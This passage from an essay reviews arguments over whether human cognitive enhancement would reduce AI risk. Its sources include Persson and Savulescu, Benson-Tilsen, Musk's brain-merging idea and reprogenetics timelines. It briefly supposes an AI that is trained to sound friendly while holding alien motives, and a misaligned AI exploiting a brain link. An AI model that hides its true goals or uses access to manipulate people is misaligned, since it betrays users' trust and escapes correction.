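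He worried most that powerful enhancement would spread widely and speed up the whole economy. He leaned, sadly, towards thinking that humanity had a better chance if the economy grew more slowly. He described being delighted by some economic news and then remembering that by his own reasoning it was bad. Tomasik (2013) gives a reason for such a view in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*: fast technological development can produce extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well.

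Muehlhauser's worry has less force today. AI has advanced very quickly without any enhanced humans, and a modest rise in IQ decades from now would do little to speed up an industry that increasingly uses AI for its own research. But the worry would apply again if AI development were successfully halted, because the pace of progress would again depend on human thinking.

### Would they see the danger sooner?

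Benson-Tilsen thinks it might even be good to have smarter people in charge of AI companies, because most of those leaders don't want everyone to die and would stop if they properly understood the risk. He compares a smarter leader to someone who understands exponential growth well enough to see the danger as soon as a pandemic reaches its first thousand cases. He adds that AI researchers can currently dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology, which would be harder if the critics were obviously cleverer and better informed than the researchers.

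A commenter on the second essay argued that the evidence already goes against this. Supposing their own IQ to be 145, they estimated that about 11 million people (later revised to about 7.5 million) were smarter than that, and said almost none of them were doing anything about the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, the commenter argued, one could have said that these people had never thought about AI, but that was no longer true. They concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

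Intelligence could greatly affect whether someone works on AI risk even if few very intelligent people do, because almost nobody of any intelligence works on it. If 500 of the 7.5 million very intelligent people worked on it, and 500 of the other eight billion, that would be about one in 15,000 of the very intelligent group, compared with one in 16 million of everyone else. But AI companies also recruit very intelligent people. If they hire ten for every one who goes into safety, producing more such people could keep the same ratio and make AI arrive sooner.

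Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through. He guessed that enhancement would prove valuable, but that it would also be important to influence other traits and to raise enhanced children in a good intellectual environment.

#### Persson and Savulescu's warning

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had raised a broader version of the problem in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement. They argued that it is much easier to do great harm than great good, and that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups do ever more harm. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress and give more people the ability to use it. They were most concerned about "ultimate harm", meaning harm that makes worthwhile life on Earth permanently impossible.

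A calculation shows why they thought a tiny minority was enough. The danger rises as more people gain the ability to destroy the world, even if nobody's morals get worse. Suppose that one person in a million would do it if they could, and that the proportion is the same among those who can. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them wants to use it is about 0.1%. With 100,000 people it is nearly 10%, and with a million it is 63%.

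Persson and Savulescu concluded that people urgently need moral enhancement as well, through drugs or genetic changes if those prove possible. They thought safe and effective methods should probably be compulsory. Bostrom (2006) drew a more optimistic lesson from a similar premise, writing in *Converging Cognitive Enhancements* that people need better cognition partly because their actions now have more far-reaching consequences.

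The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that Persson and Savulescu had exaggerated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits. She argued that moral enhancement would require much research, and that cognitively enhanced scientists might develop it sooner. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a very small risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. The philosopher John Harris argued that better reasoning already makes people more moral, because it helps them foresee the results of their actions. He also objected that a treatment that made people unable to choose wrongly would take away their freedom.

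Harris is right that many disasters come from poor foresight, and Benson-Tilsen hopes smarter AI researchers would avoid this kind of mistake. But foresight doesn't protect against someone who wants to cause harm. It also doesn't help much with competition, where each developer may see the danger and continue because a rival will otherwise get there first. Vinge worried about such a race in 1998.

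Benson-Tilsen also lists the worry about wisdom. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Enhancement is likely to be lopsided in this way, because researchers can only increase what they can measure, and IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom. He replies in the first essay that wisdom and judgment are also hard mental work, and that people may need more brainpower to get better at them.

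### Would they still share ordinary human values?

*If Anyone Builds It* describes humans as "pre-aligned" because even the smartest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. A modestly enhanced person would still have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as other people. However, an AI trained to sound friendly might have motives completely unlike a human's.

The best argument for preferring enhanced people is that they would keep human motives and limits. Someone with an IQ of 180 and ordinary selfishness still wants a world with people in it, has friends and relatives, grows old, and can't make a million copies of themselves overnight. But this difference from AI is one of degree, and it shrinks as the enhancement gets more extreme. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk of altered or alien values is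 much higher for a simulated brain. The deeper brain structures that matter most for values vary more in their biology than the cortex does, so they would be harder to copy accurately, and programmers would be tempted to fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work.

Even if enhancement preserved human nature perfectly, it would preserve ambition too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *If Anyone Builds It* that people could reasonably fear that a group of enhanced geniuses would seize power. They think the problem is manageable if the people enhanced are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives.

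Those safeguards suit adults, because someone could watch how an adult behaves for years before offering a treatment, and stop it if the person changed. But the only methods with much chance of a large gain start with an embryo, and nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic. An institution could wait until the children grew up and hire only those who seemed trustworthy, but the others would be just as intelligent and could work for somebody else.

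*HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that enhanced people may not be a random sample of the population. If enhancement is controversial, the first parents to use it might be unusually confident, reckless or fond of technology, and might raise their children to serve a cause. The children could grow up bitter and inclined to ignore society's rules if other people persecute them. The smartest people alive might also get used to being right and stop taking advice. These concerns are guesses, since no such children exist. Most of the concerns would not apply if enhancement became as ordinary as IVF.

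#### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen asks those who think that more intelligence would be dangerous on balance whether making people *less* intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. If not, they must believe that the present level is about the best one, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord introduced this reasoning in 2006 as the "reversal test", to detect bias towards whatever already exists.

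The challenge is fair, but there are two ways to answer it. One is to accept that a somewhat less intelligent humanity might be safer, because it would take longer to invent superintelligence. This sounds unattractive but isn't absurd. The other, from the second essay, is that laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people as they are, so a quick change in either direction could disrupt them, even if no particular level of intelligence is ideal. This is more a reason to change slowly than a reason not to change.

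### Who would get it?

Vinge's reviewer had warned about a sinister elite. The worry still applies to the modern safety arguments, but the answers to it have to be different. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses working on alignment. Its members could be chosen and carefully supervised, but they would still be an elite, and they would know better than anyone how to build a superintelligence.

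Benson-Tilsen assumes instead that everyone could use the technology. He thinks restricting it would be impractical, morally doubtful and likely to cause conflict. He also argues that most people don't want anyone to take reckless risks with AI, so if everyone became more capable, the majority would get better at restraining the few who would take those risks. A technology available only to a minority could help that minority escape the rules.

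If access to enhancement is open, nobody can direct the extra talent towards safety. Governments would get more alignment researchers, but also more people in every other field, including AI development. Muehlhauser had considered keeping enhancement secret for friendly-AI researchers, and thought it looked very hard. He could see it working only if the technique had a serious drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that dedicated altruists might accept but most AI researchers would refuse.

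Even if everyone had legal access, the first users would probably be rich. If one country banned the technology, its neighbours might still use it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that a government could respond to another country's enhancement programme by speeding up its own AI research to avoid falling behind. In that case, enhancement would increase the danger from AI before the first enhanced children had grown up.

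Benson-Tilsen hopes for the opposite effect. People say they want AI because it will cure diseases and create wealth. He argues that if millions of human geniuses were already doing this, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. This might weaken public support for risky AI, but it seems unlikely to stop AI companies, which expect machines to be cheaper than geniuses, work without sleep and be ready much sooner.

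### Could people merge with AI instead?

In a 2016 interview, Elon Musk proposed combining humans with AI instead of choosing between them. He said that people are already partly digital because they rely on phones and computers, but that the connection is far too slow. If a brain implant could make it fast enough, people would become part human and part AI. He argued that if anyone who wanted an implant could have one, there would be no need to fear an AI dictator, because people would collectively be the AI.

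Bostrom had already objected to most of this in *Superintelligence*. Like Sandberg, he thought healthy people had little reason to risk surgery when they could use an external device. Faster input wouldn't help much, since the eyes already deliver more information than the brain can use. Each brain also develops its own way of representing ideas, so a computer can't copy knowledge into it like a file. To think faster, a person would need better machinery for making sense of the information. That machinery includes almost the whole brain, and engineers who could build a replacement for it would have built an AI.

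Yudkowsky and Soares support human enhancement but reject the idea that it could keep pace with AI. The *If Anyone Builds It* piece *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology, which could never have competed with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build the racing car first.

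Musk's proposal also assumes that the human half of a merged mind would stay in charge. In chess, human partners stopped adding anything once the engines were strong enough, and a faster connection between player and engine would not have changed that. If the AI half did nearly all of the thinking, its goals would matter far more than the human's, so someone would still have to align it. A fast link might also make things worse by giving a misaligned AI direct access to its user's brain.

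The futurist Jamais Cascio made a milder case in *The Atlantic* in 2009. According to Foresight Institute's *Smart Cascio article in Atlantic*, he argued that drugs, handheld computers and Google were already making people effectively smarter, as writing had done before them. He suspected that a stand-alone artificial mind would be more a narrowly useful tool than an apocalyptic threat. Anissimov disagreed. AI has since turned out to be useful for nearly every kind of mental work. If its uses had stayed narrow, as Cascio suspected, people could have gone on amplifying themselves without worrying about alignment.

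### What supporters say about the delay

In 2026 the most common objection to reprogenetics (changing or choosing the genes that children inherit) is that children take twenty years to grow up, and advanced AI may arrive sooner. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, is a reply by a supporter who calls genetic methods probably the best route to strong amplification. *New cause area*, which appeared in March 2026 and asks for more funding, accepts that pausing or slowing AI is the top priority. But it argues that humanity will still need a long-term way out of the danger, and that finding one in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, even if AI is likely to arrive within 15 years.

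That figure is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and that there is an even chance of it within 15 years. The probability that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is

2^(−40/15) − 2^(−50/15) ≈ 0.157 − 0.099 ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. To reduce the total risk by one percentage point, the enhanced people would have to prevent disaster in about one in six of those cases. This is optimistic but not ridiculous.

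The result depends heavily on the forecast. If there is an even chance of dangerous AI within five years, the probability that it first arrives in that later decade is only about 0.3%, so even perfect success would gain at most that much. Someone who expects AI very soon should therefore spend nearly all their effort on slowing it down or making it safe, unless they think a long halt is likely, since a halt would make a later arrival more probable.

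### What the modern debate took from the 1990s

Several of the old arguments have come back with little change. Vinge argued that amplifiers can start from a working mind, and the current claim that humans are pre-aligned is similar, though it is more about motives than abilities. His fears about elites and inherited aggression are still the main objections. Crocker compared capability without control to a rocket car with no steering wheel, and Benson-Tilsen makes a similar comparison to a very strong toddler. Finney's preference for copying intelligence without understanding it has become the basis of the genetic approach.

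Other ideas have mostly disappeared from discussions of AI safety. Hardly anyone now expects smart drugs to produce the people who will solve alignment, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is equally dismissive of mnemonics and of software that acts as an external brain. Sandberg's effective intelligence has lost its place because a researcher who relies on a powerful AI to solve alignment has to trust the kind of system that alignment is meant to make trustworthy. The Extropians' ambition to improve their own minds has also faded, and today's supporters mostly hope that other people's children will have better minds.

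The new arguments are about order and timing. People in the 1990s asked whether amplification or AI would come first, but few proposed delaying one for the sake of the other, and Vinge thought nobody could. The idea that enhancement might speed up alignment more than it speeds up AI mostly came later, as did the plan for an international halt. In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted enhanced children because they might help bring about the singularity sooner, but he now wants governments to delay it until enhanced adults have had decades to prepare.
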